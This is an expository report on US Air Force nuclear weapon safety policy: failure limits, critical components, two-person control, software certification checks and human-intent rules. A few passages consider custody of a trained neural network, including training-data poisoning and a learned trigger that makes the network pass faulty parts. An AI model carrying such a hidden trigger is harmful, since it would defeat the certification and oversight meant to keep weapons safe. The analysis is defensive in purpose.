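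These figures come from the 2020 manual as amended in February 2023, which appears to be the latest public edition. The temporary memorandum of September 2023 did not change either set of limits, so they apply whether or not the memorandum has expired. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* describes a rewrite of the companion manual on software. Systems already in service do not have to change solely to meet newer criteria, but modified systems must meet them unless officials grant an exception.

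### Why authorization has no number

Authorization has no failure limit because safety evaluators do not count the lock as a safety feature. For aircraft, they treat the authorization device as part of command and control and assume that someone has already unlocked it. The bomb in the example must therefore meet all its other limits with its permissive action link unlocked. Any protection the lock provides against accidents is in addition to what those limits require.

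The Department of the Air Force allows an exception for ground-launched missiles if their users agree not to activate the authorization device until immediately before use. Evaluators may then count the device's contribution to safety, because it will be locked for nearly all of the missile's life.

A failure rate is also a poor measure of the lock, because its main purpose is to stop a determined attacker, who does not behave like a random fault. Even so, separate numerical standards cover unauthorized actions. The 1994 manual required authorization devices to meet them, and the current one requires the same of launch codes sent to ground-launched missiles. Neither manual gives the figures, and designers have to ask the Air Force's safety staff for the current ones.

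### The Walske criteria

The limits on accidental yield go back to a March 1968 letter from Carl Walske, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, which represented the military to the Atomic Energy Commission. Officials had been using probabilities for years without agreeing on what the numbers meant. According to Weaver, one early Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. It proposed a maximum of 1 accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 years for atomic bombs.

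By the late 1960s, it was often unclear whether a probability limit applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, or to one year or a weapon's lifetime. A typical requirement allowed a 1 in 1 million chance of premature detonation. If that limit applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons would have about a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental detonation. A limit of 1 in 1 billion per weapon reduces the chance for the stockpile to 1 in 100,000.

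*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) quotes Walske's letter, which set two limits. Before a weapon receives its prearm signal, the chance that faulty components cause a nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in 1 billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal environments. In abnormal environments, it must not exceed 1 in 1 million per exposure or accident. The second limit assumes the accident has already happened, so designers cannot meet it by arguing that crashes are rare.

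The Air Force's current limits on yield still use both figures. Walske's letter also had a counterpart to the limit of 1 in 10,000, for the period after launch but before the final arming signal. Walske separately required one-point safety, for which the Department of Defense now limits the chance of a yield greater than four pounds of TNT to 1 in 1 million.

The limits on critical functions are less directly connected to Walske's criteria, which covered bombs and warheads and assumed that no prearm signal had arrived. Those criteria would offer little protection if aircraft often sent that signal by mistake, so the Air Force also needed limits for the delivery system. In 1994 it kept these limits in a separate instruction, and it later moved them into the design manual.

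Engineers also needed a way to show that they had met the limit. According to Weaver, a safety group at Sandia concluded that there had been too few accidents for a meaningful estimate. Earlier analysts had built elaborate models on assumptions about how parts would fail, such as that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit. When the group burned real circuit boards, some melted and made new connections instead. The group then turned to designs whose behaviour in an accident engineers could predict from well-understood physical properties.

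Testing alone could not confirm the numbers either. Wolfgang estimates that to verify a failure rate of 1 in 1 million, engineers would need to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than they would ever make for the weapons themselves. Similar arithmetic would apply to tests of a trained network, although copies of software cost much less than stronglinks.

Designers instead combine several protections, each of which may fail more often. If two independent stronglinks each fail once in 1,000 cases, both will fail once in 1 million. A third such protection lowers the rate to once in 1 billion. In Wolfgang's simplified warhead, an ordinary safety switch and two stronglinks together meet the limit for normal environments. He assumes that an accident destroys the switch, so the two stronglinks alone must meet the limit of 1 in 1 million for accidents.

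The multiplication works only if the protections fail independently. Designers therefore usually choose two different kinds of stronglink, so that one flaw is less likely to defeat both. A fuel fire can still weaken both at once, so the design depends on the weaklink failing before the stronglinks do. Wolfgang compares the stronglink and weaklink to a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire.

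## How parts are designated critical components

Engineers calculate whether a critical function meets its failure limits by analysing particular parts, so anyone who swaps or alters one of those parts can invalidate the calculation. The Air Force therefore designates certain parts as critical components and tries to ensure that nobody is alone with a certified one.

### The definition and who applies it

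In its 2020 instruction on nuclear surety, the Department of the Air Force defines a critical component as a part that, if bypassed, activated or tampered with, could authorize, prearm or arm a weapon, launch a platform carrying one, or send a weapon to an unauthorized target. A part also qualifies if interfering with it could "contribute to" one of these results. In 1997 the department explained that this phrase covers a part that would play an important role in an unauthorized launch but could not cause one alone.

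The definition is also narrower in that it omits release, which is a critical function, and does not mention parts that simply break. Parts it leaves out may still need certification, because the department requires it for everything that directly controls a critical function and for equipment whose failure could make it harder for operators to monitor a weapon or make it safe.

A part that fits the definition becomes a critical component only when officials designate it. The programme manager recommends parts to the Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group, the panel that reviews Air Force weapon systems against the four surety standards, and the group designates them. The Air Force Safety Center's Weapons Safety Division can designate parts that the group has not, and the group then reviews the division's choices. The National Security Agency can also request designation for hardware and software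 that it produces.

The group used to have less power. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Critical Components* (1993), Instruction 91-105, it only recommended parts for designation, and Air Force headquarters approved or rejected them. The Department of the Air Force replaced the last edition of that instruction in 2020, when it merged five surety instructions into one.

### Software, storage media and code equipment

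The 1993 instruction let officials designate "hardware, software, media, or code components". The current one refers to hardware and software items, but the Air Force still applies the label to storage media. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026) lists the critical components used in targeting for the Minuteman III, a land-based nuclear missile. They include programs, a database and hard drives. The table compares some of them with items the command does not consider critical.

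| Item | What it does or contains | Critical component? |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting program | Simulates a missile's flight to calculate values for each launcher and target | Yes |
| Missile parameter database | Mass properties of missiles and re-entry systems, and a model of the Earth | Yes |
| Flight program | Uses the calculated values | Yes |
| QUICK | Checks the launch site database | Yes |
| Hard drives of the targeting computer | Storage for the system that produces targeting databases | Yes |
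| Launch site database | Location, gravity values and timer settings for each site | No |
| MERGER | Produces the launch site database | No |
| Target and execution plan discs | Targets, timing and execution options | No |

The command keeps operational versions of all eight under two-person control, so an item can need guarding without the label.

MERGER, the program that produces the launch site database, has no nuclear certification, but QUICK, which checks the result, does. QUICK should therefore detect an error or malicious change in MERGER before the database reaches a missile. The omission of the target discs is stranger, since the definition covers sending a weapon to an unauthorized target. The command does not explain this omission, but the Department of the Air Force separately requires weapon systems to protect target data as "critical data".

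The list also changes over time. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2019) named the targeting computer system as a whole, while the 2026 edition names only its hard drives.

Equipment that loads codes can also be designated a critical component. The National Security Agency may label any device, material, software or information a "code component", and the Air Force's rules for critical components include special provisions for them. For example, if an operational code passes through a device and technicians cannot overwrite the code, the device must stay under two-person control or in approved storage.

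### One guidance set, from certification to storage

The Minuteman III's guidance set is a critical component made mostly of hardware. It contains gyroscopes, accelerometers and the computer that guides the missile. The 1970 version had more than 17,000 parts, according to *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024).

Certification has two stages. Evaluators first check the design against the Air Force's safety criteria. If it passes, the Weapons Safety Division notifies the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, which adds the item to the Master Nuclear Certification List. Staff may use only this list to confirm an item's certification. The list also identifies which items are critical components.

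Design certification covers a type of guidance set. Before installing an individual set, technicians must also verify that it works as certified and that safeguards address every credible threat. The Department of the Air Force calls this step OPCERT, but its rules use the full term "operational certification" to mean the approval of a unit's people and training for the nuclear mission.

A certified guidance set carries a label, which staff must cover whenever the set is not certified for use. Staff may not mark the outside of a building or aircraft to show that it contains critical components, presumably because this would help a thief.

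The Defense Department's courier service transports certified sets, using either a two-person team or tamper-detection devices to protect them. In storage, a set needs the same devices or an approved vault or container. No single person may be able to open the entrance, and motion and door sensors must report to a staffed post elsewhere. If a guidance set without codes must stay overnight at a missile crew's site, staff keep it in a no-lone zone, an area where the two-person rule applies.

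### The two-person rule

Each member of a two-person team must be able to spot a wrong step, be trained in surety, be assigned to the task and be certified under the personnel reliability programme. A guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the second person for somebody inside.

A violation occurs when a lone person in a no-lone zone has had the *opportunity* to tamper with a weapon or critical component, even if they damaged nothing. The department defines opportunity as having the necessary time and physical proximity. A technician may therefore use a lavatory inside the zone unobserved if it gives no access to the weapon and at least two other team members know where the technician is.

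The rule's stated aim has become more modest. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) described it as a way to make sure that a lone person cannot perform an unauthorized act. In the 2020 instruction, the rule's aim is only to minimize and detect opportunities for such an act.

Because two people could conspire, the surety group also requires split handling for some parts, which prevents any one team from having access to an entire launch function. Split knowledge does the same for information. Older U.S. Air Force missile safety rules barred any person or team from holding codes and coding devices that together would reveal the information needed for a launch.

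### Seals and lost certification

Technicians can seal a switch or cover with wire and a soft seal crimped with a distinctive mark, or with a numbered seal that locks permanently. Only a two-person team may attach these seals, and people who do not install them must keep the unused ones. A tamper-detection indicator, a more specialized device that the National Security Agency develops, shows whether someone has activated a component or reached its interior.

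If a seal is broken, staff must keep control of the system, investigate, and check its integrity before resealing it. A broken seal does not prove sabotage, and staff do not have to file a mishap report if they broke it by accident during authorized work.

An improperly stored component loses its certification unless investigators positively rule out tampering. It also loses certification if someone connects it to an uncertified interface. Technicians must repeat OPCERT before the component can return to use, as they must whenever two-person control has lapsed.

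When technicians retire a component, they remove its codes and classified material before ending two-person control. Some code devices have no removal procedure and must stay under two-person control until all their codes are out of date.

Software goes through similar stages. After an independent safety analysis, the government makes a "bit-for-bit comparison", presumably to confirm that the delivered copy matches the one analyzed. It then keeps the software under two-person control until it is decertified or destroyed. Before loading the software, missile units check it against the Master Nuclear Certification List. If they load the wrong version at a launch site, they may have to take the missile off alert.

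### Certifying the people

The two-person rule depends on trustworthy people, so the military also certifies personnel. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (1993) applied to people whose duties involved nuclear weapons "and critical components". The programme now also covers nuclear command and control systems and special nuclear material. The U.S. Department of Defense (2015) requires people to demonstrate reliability before certification and evaluates them continuously afterwards.

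Wellerstein (2018) reproduces the criteria in *DOD Instruction 5210.42*. Members must be US citizens with security clearances, which officials reinvestigate every five years. They must also be technically proficient, emotionally stable and flexible enough to work in emergencies, and have a "positive attitude" toward nuclear weapons duty. Some people start work with an interim certification, but two of them may not form a team together.

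In the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), "critical" describes a job, not a piece of equipment. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), the programme divides jobs into controlled positions, which require a Secret clearance, and critical positions, which require Top Secret.

### Other meanings of "critical"

Department of Defense Instruction 5200.44 uses the term "mission critical function" for a function whose compromise would make a system less effective at its core mission. The instruction applies to both conventional and nuclear systems, and mainly addresses vulnerable or sabotaged electronics and software. Engineers also call the parts that perform these functions "critical components", which can cause confusion. The U.S. Air Force's guidebook on systems security (2020) describes a separate process for identifying them.

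In general system safety, an item is safety-critical if it could cause one of the most severe kinds of mishap, such as a fatal accident. The Department of the Air Force applies the military's general safety standard to hazards unrelated to nuclear weapons or the surety standards. For nuclear risks, it adds three levels above the usual low-to-high range: very high, extreme and existential.

A bomber's engine controls are both safety-critical and mission-critical, since their failure could kill the crew and end the mission. But tampering with them would not arm a bomb, so they are probably not critical components in the nuclear sense.

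Equipment that passes an authorization code to a weapon could be a critical component, because the definition includes authorization. The separate directive on nuclear command and control, which the U.S. Department of Defense (2014) lists as *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Command and Control, Safety, and Security*, does not rule this out.

### Custody of a trained network

The Air Force's rules on critical components do not mention machine learning, so we can only infer how they would apply to a trained network. The missile parameter database is a useful precedent because it shows that the Air Force can designate a file of numbers as a critical component. However, an engineer can check a missile's recorded mass by measuring it, whereas a single network parameter usually has no physical meaning to check.

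If officials designated the parameters of the network that checks photographs of electrical connectors, analysts would evaluate the frozen network, technicians would compare each copy with the evaluated version, and staff would keep the parameter file under two-person control. These steps would protect well against substitution, because the next comparison would reveal a change to even one parameter. The two-person team would have to rely on that comparison rather than on watching each other.

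The method would not suit a network that kept learning in service, because the comparison could not distinguish learning from tampering.

Custody also doesn't protect against a flaw the network learned in training. If the network passes damaged connectors whenever a certain smudge appears, every copy that passes the comparison has the same flaw. Repeating OPCERT might not reveal it either, because OPCERT checks whether a component works as certified, and the network was certified with the flaw.

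Earlier custody could help protect against deliberate flaws. The Department of the Air Force allows two-person control to begin when a component is in production, which for a network could mean during training. Teams could then guard the training photographs and computers, making it harder for an insider to poison the data, but the second person would still have to notice a few bad photographs among thousands. A network can also learn a misleading pattern from photographs that nobody has altered.

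If staff discovered such a learned flaw, the Weapons Safety Division would have to withdraw the design certification, because the flaw would affect every copy. The division can do this when analysis, testing or use shows that an item is not safe enough. Resealing or recertifying one copy would only address a problem with that copy, such as a broken seal.

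## Which software counts as nuclear critical, and how it is checked

Two-person control and file comparisons protect software after evaluators have approved it. The level of scrutiny before approval depends mostly on what the software could do to a few important messages, which the Department of the Air Force calls Critical Signals. The department describes this system in Manual 91-119, its design criteria for nuclear weapon software.

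### What counts as software

Besides programs, the department's definition of software includes any scripts, external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect how a weapon system operates. A file that contains only numbers, such as the weights of a trained neural network, can therefore count as software.

Some chips also qualify, including field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, and application-specific integrated circuits, whose logic is built in permanently. For both types, engineers write a description of the logic, and tools translate it into a working circuit. Mistakes and malicious changes can enter much as they do in ordinary programming, so the department applies many of the same rules. In general, it aims to cover the product of "any technology involving automatic translation from a design language to an operational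 format".

The manual applies to software that handles data for any of eight purposes: authorizing, prearming, arming, launching, releasing, targeting or monitoring a nuclear weapon, or making it safe. It also covers software that only stores the data or passes it on. A program that only shows the crew a bomb's status is covered because this counts as monitoring. Software that only exchanges data with such programs is covered too, but it usually gets a lighter check.

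The scope also includes software written specifically to control "essential facility systems". According to the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), these include hoists, lightning protection, power supplies, security systems and radiation monitors in buildings that hold nuclear weapons.

Programme offices, which acquire and maintain the weapon systems, can exempt some commercial software in these buildings. For example, the software inside a commercial hoist can be exempt if it is the same in every identical hoist, the base uses the hoist as its maker intended, and nobody can change the software without the maker's permission. Licensed software that has been on the market for at least five years can also be exempt, as can software whose failure could not reduce safety. An office should still describe the exempt software and give its reasons for the exemption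 when it applies for certification.

Software for planning aircraft missions does not need safety certification either. The department reasons that the operator establishes human intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. If a planning program proposed the wrong target, the operator or some other check would have to catch the error.

### The seven Critical Signals

A Critical Signal is an action or message that intentionally helps to activate a critical function properly, or to disable one for safety. The Department of the Air Force lists seven, six of which match the critical functions: authorize, prearm, launch, release, arm and navigation validation. Under navigation validation, the department also protects target data as a Critical Signal, even though targeting is no longer on its list of critical functions.

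The seventh is the Safing Command, which prevents launch or release, or makes the weapon unable to detonate. Safing is not itself a critical function, but if the command is lost, the weapon could stay ready for use after the crew has changed its mind. The department therefore protects the command as a Critical Signal.

The weapon system may send a Safing Command by itself, for example when it detects a fault that could affect another Critical Signal. The other six Critical Signals must begin with human intent, meaning the action of an authorized person.

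Software can therefore endanger safety by creating or passing on an unauthorized signal, or by failing to deliver a Safing Command. If it loses a prearm signal, the weapon will not be ready when the crew wants it, but the department generally treats that as a reliability problem.

Each programme office must trace every Critical Signal in its system from the human action to the function it activates. The analysis lists all the components on that path, what each could do to the signal, and what protects the signal from it.

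### The impact test

A Critical Signal may pass through many processors, programs and data links, most of which cannot do it any meaningful harm. The Department of the Air Force considers a component to have an impact on the signal if it meets either of two conditions:

- Its designers gave it the ability to interpret what the signal means.
- It can alter the signal in a way that would wrongly activate a critical function or keep the system from returning to a safe state.

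The second condition does not apply if the receiver can verify that the signal is intact and valid. The receiver should also be able to verify the signal's source. Software is nuclear critical if it can affect a Critical Signal or prevent the transmission of a Safing Command.

The department gives the example of a converter that changes a prearm signal from one digital form to another. Suppose the cockpit computer encrypts the signal, the converter repackages it for a different data link, and a computer near the bomb decrypts it. The converter does not have the key, so it cannot read the message and does not meet the first condition. It could still flip some bits, but the receiver would reject the damaged message. The converter therefore has no safety impact on the signal.

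This conclusion depends on the receiver's checks as well as on secrecy. With some kinds of encryption, an attacker can change chosen bits of a message without being able to read it. A faulty converter could also store a genuine prearm message and resend it later. The receiver therefore needs a way to detect altered messages and reject old ones.

Small design changes would make the converter nuclear critical. If engineers gave it the key so that it could record each message's type, it would meet the first condition even if it never altered anything. If they removed the encryption and the receiver had no other way to verify the message, the converter would meet the second condition.

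The Safing Command is a harder case because encryption does not stop a converter from dropping a message. A literal reading of the definition makes any converter that could block a Safing Command nuclear critical. But the department also recommends a lighter check for some components that only pass Safing Commands along, and it does not explain how to reconcile this with the definition.

Designers can reduce the danger by making the system return to a safe state when messages stop. The department describes a small device between the main processor and the critical function that checks for a regular "keep alive" message. If the messages stop for long enough, the device deactivates all critical functions. A complete converter failure would therefore trigger a return to the safe state, but a converter that dropped only the Safing Command and still passed the "keep alive" messages could defeat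 the device.

### Sharing memory with critical software

A program can also be dangerous because of where it runs. For example, a bomber's map display might use the same memory as the software that handles prearm consent. If a bug made the display write one item too many to a list, it could overwrite the stored value that records whether the crew has consented. The consent software could then act on the wrong value even if it had no bugs of its own.

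The Department of the Air Force therefore recommends the strictest check for any component that shares a memory partition with software that affects a Critical Signal. A partition is a region of memory that programs outside it cannot change. The same rule applies if the memory has no partitions, or if both components are on the same programmable chip. In the example, the map display would get the same check as the consent software.

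To avoid this, designers can put the two programs on separate single-core processors or use an operating system that strictly enforces partitions. Separate cores on one processor are generally not enough because they usually share some memory. The rule gives developers a strong reason to isolate nuclear critical software and keep it small, since every program that shares its memory adds to the checking required.

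### Three levels of checking

The Air Force has three checks for nuclear weapon software. The lightest is Nuclear Safety Regression Testing, which repeats tests after an update. The Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) is an independent check that software meets the nuclear safety requirements. The Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) is stricter and also looks for unintended actions and sabotage. The Department of the Air Force publishes guidelines on when to use each check, and the Nuclear Weapons Safety Branch of the Air Force Safety Center decides which to use.

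| | Regression testing | NSATE | NSCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical trigger | An update that is unlikely to affect Critical Signals | Software that carries target data, supplies navigation data or tests critical components | Software that starts, affects or validates a Critical Signal, or shares memory with software that affects one |
| Who does it | The developer, or a body the programme office chooses | An independent organization | An independent organization |
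| Search for sabotage | No | No | Yes |
| Final bit-for-bit comparison | Not a standard step | Yes | Yes |

**Regression testing.** Suppose a developer updates a maintenance display that reads status data from the prearm software. The prearm software has not changed, but the updated display might interact with it unexpectedly. The developer reruns all its tests to check that Critical Signals operate only when authorized, that Safing Commands always work, and that the two programs exchange data correctly. The department wants these tests to focus on the connections between programs, because a test of the whole system might miss a fault in them.

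If an update forces the developer to rebuild nuclear critical software from unchanged source code, the developer should show that the result is identical to the certified version. The safety branch can also call for regression testing when many small changes to uncertified software, perhaps over several releases, could together affect a Critical Signal.

Software that supplies navigation data normally needs only an NSATE. It may not need even that if the weapon system combines at least two independent sources that work in different ways, such as an inertial system and a radar. The program that combines the sources would then most likely need an NSCCA, because an error in it could affect navigation validation.

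Test equipment often also needs an NSATE, because it could pass a faulty part or generate an unauthorized signal during a test. Updates that change only the limits for passing a test appear to be exempt.

The level can also depend on whether a person is involved. The guidelines call for an NSATE if software works with a human operator to help protect a weapon system from intruders or abnormal environments, and for an NSCCA if the software is solely responsible for that protection.

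In both an NSATE and an NSCCA, an independent team derives broad safety objectives from the system's certification plan, breaks them down into detailed requirements, and designs a way to verify each requirement. For example, one objective might be that the software never sends a prearm signal without consent. A detailed requirement could be that the sending routine first checks the stored consent value, and testers could try to run the routine with that value missing. The team must show that its requirements cover every objective, and the safety branch approves the plan before work begins.

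The team examines the source code, including code that another program generated, and may not rely on documents and models alone. The department expects all source code to be "intelligible and easily audited". The final check uses the production software on hardware equivalent to the real hardware, or on a simulation that the team can show is equivalent.

The team must be independent of the developer in its management, funding and technical work. The two must not belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, they must not share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. Former team members must not join the developer's side of the programme for three years or the length of the latest release cycle, whichever is longer.

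The NSATE team also keeps its methods secret. Its members sign nondisclosure agreements, and their fault reports should not reveal which procedure found each fault. Otherwise a developer could write software to pass the known tests, and a saboteur could learn what the tests don't check. The team may use the developer's test procedures but may not give the developer improved versions of them.

An NSCCA team must also verify that the software performs its authorized functions "and nothing else". For example, a program could meet every stated requirement but contain a hidden instruction to send a prearm signal on a certain date. Ordinary tests would miss it unless someone ran them on that date. An NSATE team might notice the instruction in the source code, but an NSCCA team has to look for such instructions.

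The other checks are designed on the assumption that any faults are accidental. An NSCCA team must write its own procedures for finding sabotage before it may see the developer's. It also protects its own work from sabotage, partly by using a record system in which people cannot forge or disown changes. If it finds signs of sabotage, it reports them directly to the safety branch. When developers modify certified software that needs an NSCCA, the team must analyse the modifications and every component that connects to the software.

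Both independent checks should end with a bit-for-bit comparison. The team obtains its own copies of the development tools, rebuilds the program from the source code it examined, and compares the result with the file the developer delivered. If someone added extra instructions to the delivered file, the two files will differ.

The comparison can miss tampering with the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine code, because both sides could use the same compromised compiler and get the same corrupted file. The department therefore requires developers to acquire such tools in ways that prevent the insertion of malicious code, for example through "blind buys" that hide the tools' nuclear purpose. If a developer changes the tools or moves the software to a different processor, the software must go through its NSATE or NSCCA again, with a focus on the effects of the change.

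The converter shows how the guidelines sort different versions of one component. The table assumes that it carries only the prearm signal.

| Version of the converter | Likely check |
|---|---|
| A commercial product without the key, on its own processor | Neither independent check |
| The same design, but with software written specifically for the weapon system | NSATE |
| A certified version after an update, still without the key | Regression testing, if the safety branch agrees |
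| A version that has the key and interprets the signal | NSCCA |
| A version without the key that shares memory with the software that decrypts the signal | NSCCA |

A commercial product may get a lighter check because its makers would not have known it would end up in a nuclear weapon system, so they had less opportunity to sabotage it for that purpose. The department still tells developers to protect the supply chain when they buy such products.

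### Deviations and certification of the whole

The Department of the Air Force advises programme offices to obtain a deviation, which is official permission to depart from a requirement, if they cannot meet one of the manual's requirements or are unsure whether they can. The process for deviations is in Chapter 8 of the Air Force's general surety instruction.

An office may submit software for certification only if it meets every surety requirement, except those for which officials have approved a deviation. The office may not submit a release with a known safety problem and promise to fix it in the next one.

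The department also does not certify parts of nuclear critical software separately from the whole. A part that is safe alone may interact badly with other critical software, or with ordinary software that exchanges data with it. Parts can interfere with each other when they share a processor or memory. For example, a navigation program and a safing program might each pass every test alone, but on the same processor the navigation program could use so much computing time that the Safing Command goes out too late.

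The safety judgement covers the complete release, even though the department prefers to list certified software components separately in the Master Nuclear Certification List. It does this to make the reasons for later changes easier to follow.

A successful NSCCA contributes to only one of the four parts of design certification. According to the Department of the Air Force, the other three cover compatibility with the weapon, the safety rules for crews, and the technical instructions.

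The whole-system approach conflicts with continuous delivery, in which developers release frequent small updates after mostly automated tests. The Department of the Air Force forbids continuous delivery for nuclear critical software and for anything else that needs an NSATE or NSCCA, because it would bypass the independent team.

Developers may use continuous delivery for other software in the same weapon system if they isolate it from the nuclear critical software. Status data can flow out of the critical software over a one-way link, but the critical software must not process anything from the frequently updated software. The updated software must be unable to decrypt Critical Signals, and regression tests must run automatically on every release. If the independent team and the safety branch accept the design, individual updates do not need a new safety certification. The branch can still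 order an NSATE or NSCCA of the unchanged critical software if many changes have accumulated in the software around it.

### The 2022 text and its planned replacement

The current public manual, last changed in August 2022, does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning. The Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) said that a rewritten edition would probably appear later that year, but in July 2026 the Air Force's official publications site still carried the 2022 version.

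According to Segura, more than 80 weapons safety experts from the Air Force, industry and other parts of government attended the three-day rewriting conference. The aims included giving programmes more flexibility and keeping up with emerging technology and cybersecurity requirements. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who headed the Weapons Safety Division, told participants his team wanted to get compliant systems to the forces "without slowing you down".

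Catanach's photograph caption suggests that the draft reorganized the rules on checking. It mentions proposed changes to section 4.3.1.2, which does not exist in the 2022 text. Section 4.3 there is a single paragraph on the detailed safety requirements that independent teams use, so the draft may have expanded that section.

None of these accounts of the rewrite mentions AI, and recent changes to related documents also give no indication of how the next edition will treat it. The Department of the Air Force reissued its top-level surety policy in January 2026 without mentioning AI or software. In March 2026 it amended its nuclear certification instruction, mainly to update references and add a tool for tracking certifications.

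### The Navy's public rules

The Navy, which operates the nation's nuclear missile submarines, does not appear to publish an equivalent software manual, but its general safety instruction contains a few relevant rules. The Department of the Navy (2010) stated that the malfunction or accidental operation of any single hardware or software component must not prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon, in normal or credible abnormal environments. It also allowed only certified software in nuclear weapon operations and required its weapon programmes to keep lists of the software they had certified.

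Another rule from 2010 required designers to protect certain complex automated systems, those that control critical functions and are meant to reduce human error, against accidental or unauthorized activation. The rule did not address mistakes the automation made after an authorized person turned it on, although the rule on single malfunctions might apply to them.

The Navy also assigned responsibility differently from the Air Force, where the Safety Center certifies the safety of designs that programme offices submit. In the Navy's 2010 system, the Director of Strategic Systems Programs both managed the Trident submarine missile programme and certified the safety of its design. The director first had to obtain independent analyses, and the group that studied the system's safety could not include anyone directly responsible for designing it. The programme office bore the burden of proof.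 But the Navy's instruction did not specify anything like the NSCCA's separate search for sabotage or the final comparison of files.

The Navy replaced the 2010 edition in 2015 and replaced that one in September 2022, so these rules may have changed. The Department of the Navy (2022) described the latest edition as substantially revised.

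## What software is forbidden to do, and what is kept for people

Software may play some part in every critical function. It may carry and check the signals that authorize, prearm, launch, release and arm a nuclear weapon, and in some cases it may work out when to send the arming signal. It may not supply the intent behind these signals, because the Department of the Air Force requires each one to start from human intent, which it defines as an authorized person's action to engage a critical function.

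The definition of human intent refers to what a person does, not what the person thinks. A pilot who switches on prearm consent has supplied human intent even if the order to attack was based on a false warning. The rule protects the path from the pilot's hand to the weapon, and whether the order was wise is a matter for command and control.

| Step | What a person must do | What software may do |
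|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Enter the unlocking information that came with the order | Check the code, pass it on and erase it |
| Prearming | Give consent | Assemble the prearm pattern after the person acts, send it and erase it |
| Launch or release | Give two distinct affirmations, one of which can be prearming | Time and send the final command |
| Arming | Nothing further | Respond to sensors that detect a real delivery |
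| Navigation validation | Enter the target data | Compare the weapon's path with the target, then approve it or withhold approval |
| Safing | Take one action, or none if the system detects a fault | Start safing by itself |

A crew cannot reach a bomb that has left the aircraft, so arming and navigation validation rely on intent that the crew gave earlier.

The Department of the Air Force also requires that ground-launched missiles launch only when people intentionally operate the authorization and launch control devices. No other system may authorize a launch, start the launch sequence, launch the missile or ignite its motor. A program that detected an incoming attack could warn commanders, but designers could not connect it to the missiles so that it could start a launch.

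The launch system must also not contain enough information to generate a launch until it receives an Emergency Action Message, the coded message that carries the launch order. Before then, even a program that ignored every other rule would lack information it needed to launch.

### Two affirmations

Launching a missile or releasing a bomb is the last irreversible step that people control. Software may send the launch or release command only after it has received two distinct human affirmations, through controls that an operator cannot activate by accident.

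The Department of the Air Force lets software send the final command automatically if people have given both affirmations earlier in the sequence. Prearming and authorization together are enough, and so are prearming and a separate launch or release action. Authorization given before the nuclear mission began does not count.

Suppose a bomber's crew receives its order in flight, unlocks the bomb and gives prearm consent. Those two actions satisfy the rule, so the aircraft's computer may calculate the release point and send the release command itself. If staff unlocked the bomb before the mission, however, the crew's prearm consent counts as only one affirmation, and someone must take a second action to release the bomb.

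The Department of the Air Force criteria for aircraft require nuclear consent to be active at the moment of release, even when the release is automated. On an aircraft that can release several nuclear weapons, a person must take a new action for each target. That action must not latch, meaning it lapses when the person stops performing it. The system may hold the action in place only if the person takes it after the aircraft has reached a set control point or region. Software can then complete the release.

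Two affirmations can come from the same person. If one person will fly a multi-crew aircraft in combat, ground staff can bypass the usual separate consent controls to let that person consent alone. The aircraft's design must prevent anyone from starting the bypass in flight.

For missile crews, the 2020 manual required a design in which no single operator could send the authorization *or* launch command. A 2023 memorandum changed "or" to "and". Read literally, the newer text stops one operator from sending both commands but not from sending either alone. The department did not explain the change, and the memorandum was due to lapse after a year.

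An affirmation means little if the person does not know what the button does. On modern aircraft they may not, because one screen has many uses and the buttons around it change function. The Department of the Air Force therefore requires a label to appear beside a button only when the button works. Each nuclear command needs its own control, a toggle switch or several distinct presses. Pressing the same button again should not turn a lock command into an unlock command, or switch prearm consent on or off.

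The screen must also indicate when it starts to control nuclear weapons, and its controls must work only while it controls them. Only one crew member at a time may control the weapons or enter target data. If the software detects a wrong entry, it must alert the operator before the mistake can have an irreversible effect. Warnings about an abnormal weapon condition must remain displayed until a person acknowledges them.

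### The prearm pattern

The prearm signal is a coded pattern that a switch inside the weapon recognizes. If software kept a ready-made copy, a programming error or an intruder could send it without the crew. The Department of the Air Force therefore restricts how software may handle the pattern at each stage:

- Source code and configuration files may not contain it in a directly usable form.
- Software may assemble it only as a result of operator action.
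- After sending it, software must overwrite every memory location that held it with an unrelated value, such as all ones.

The phrase "directly usable" seems to allow an incomplete or encrypted copy. For instance, a program could store part of the pattern and get the rest from what the operator enters.

Software also may not repair a damaged prearm pattern or authorization code, except through mathematically deterministic error correction. In this technique, the sender adds extra digits calculated from the message. If interference changes a few digits, the receiver can use the extra ones to calculate the original. The department names Reed-Solomon coding, a common method of this kind, as acceptable. A program that changed a nearly correct pattern to match the expected one would break the rule.

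Guesswork is dangerous because the pattern is useful only if an accident is unlikely to produce it. Only one of the roughly 16.8 million possible 24-step patterns is correct. If software corrected any pattern with a single wrong step, 25 patterns would work, and a random sequence would succeed about once in 671,000 tries. If it corrected up to two wrong steps, 301 patterns would work, and a random sequence would succeed about once in 56,000 tries. Error-correcting codes avoid most of this problem because random input would also have to closely match the added digits. A trained network that inferred the intended pattern from a garbled one would almost certainly fall under the ban.

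The lowest-level routine that starts or passes on a Critical Signal must do nothing else. It must itself check that the system is in the right state and that all the preconditions hold, and the software must notify the operator if they do not. If a fault elsewhere in the program calls the routine at the wrong time, these checks should stop it from sending the signal.

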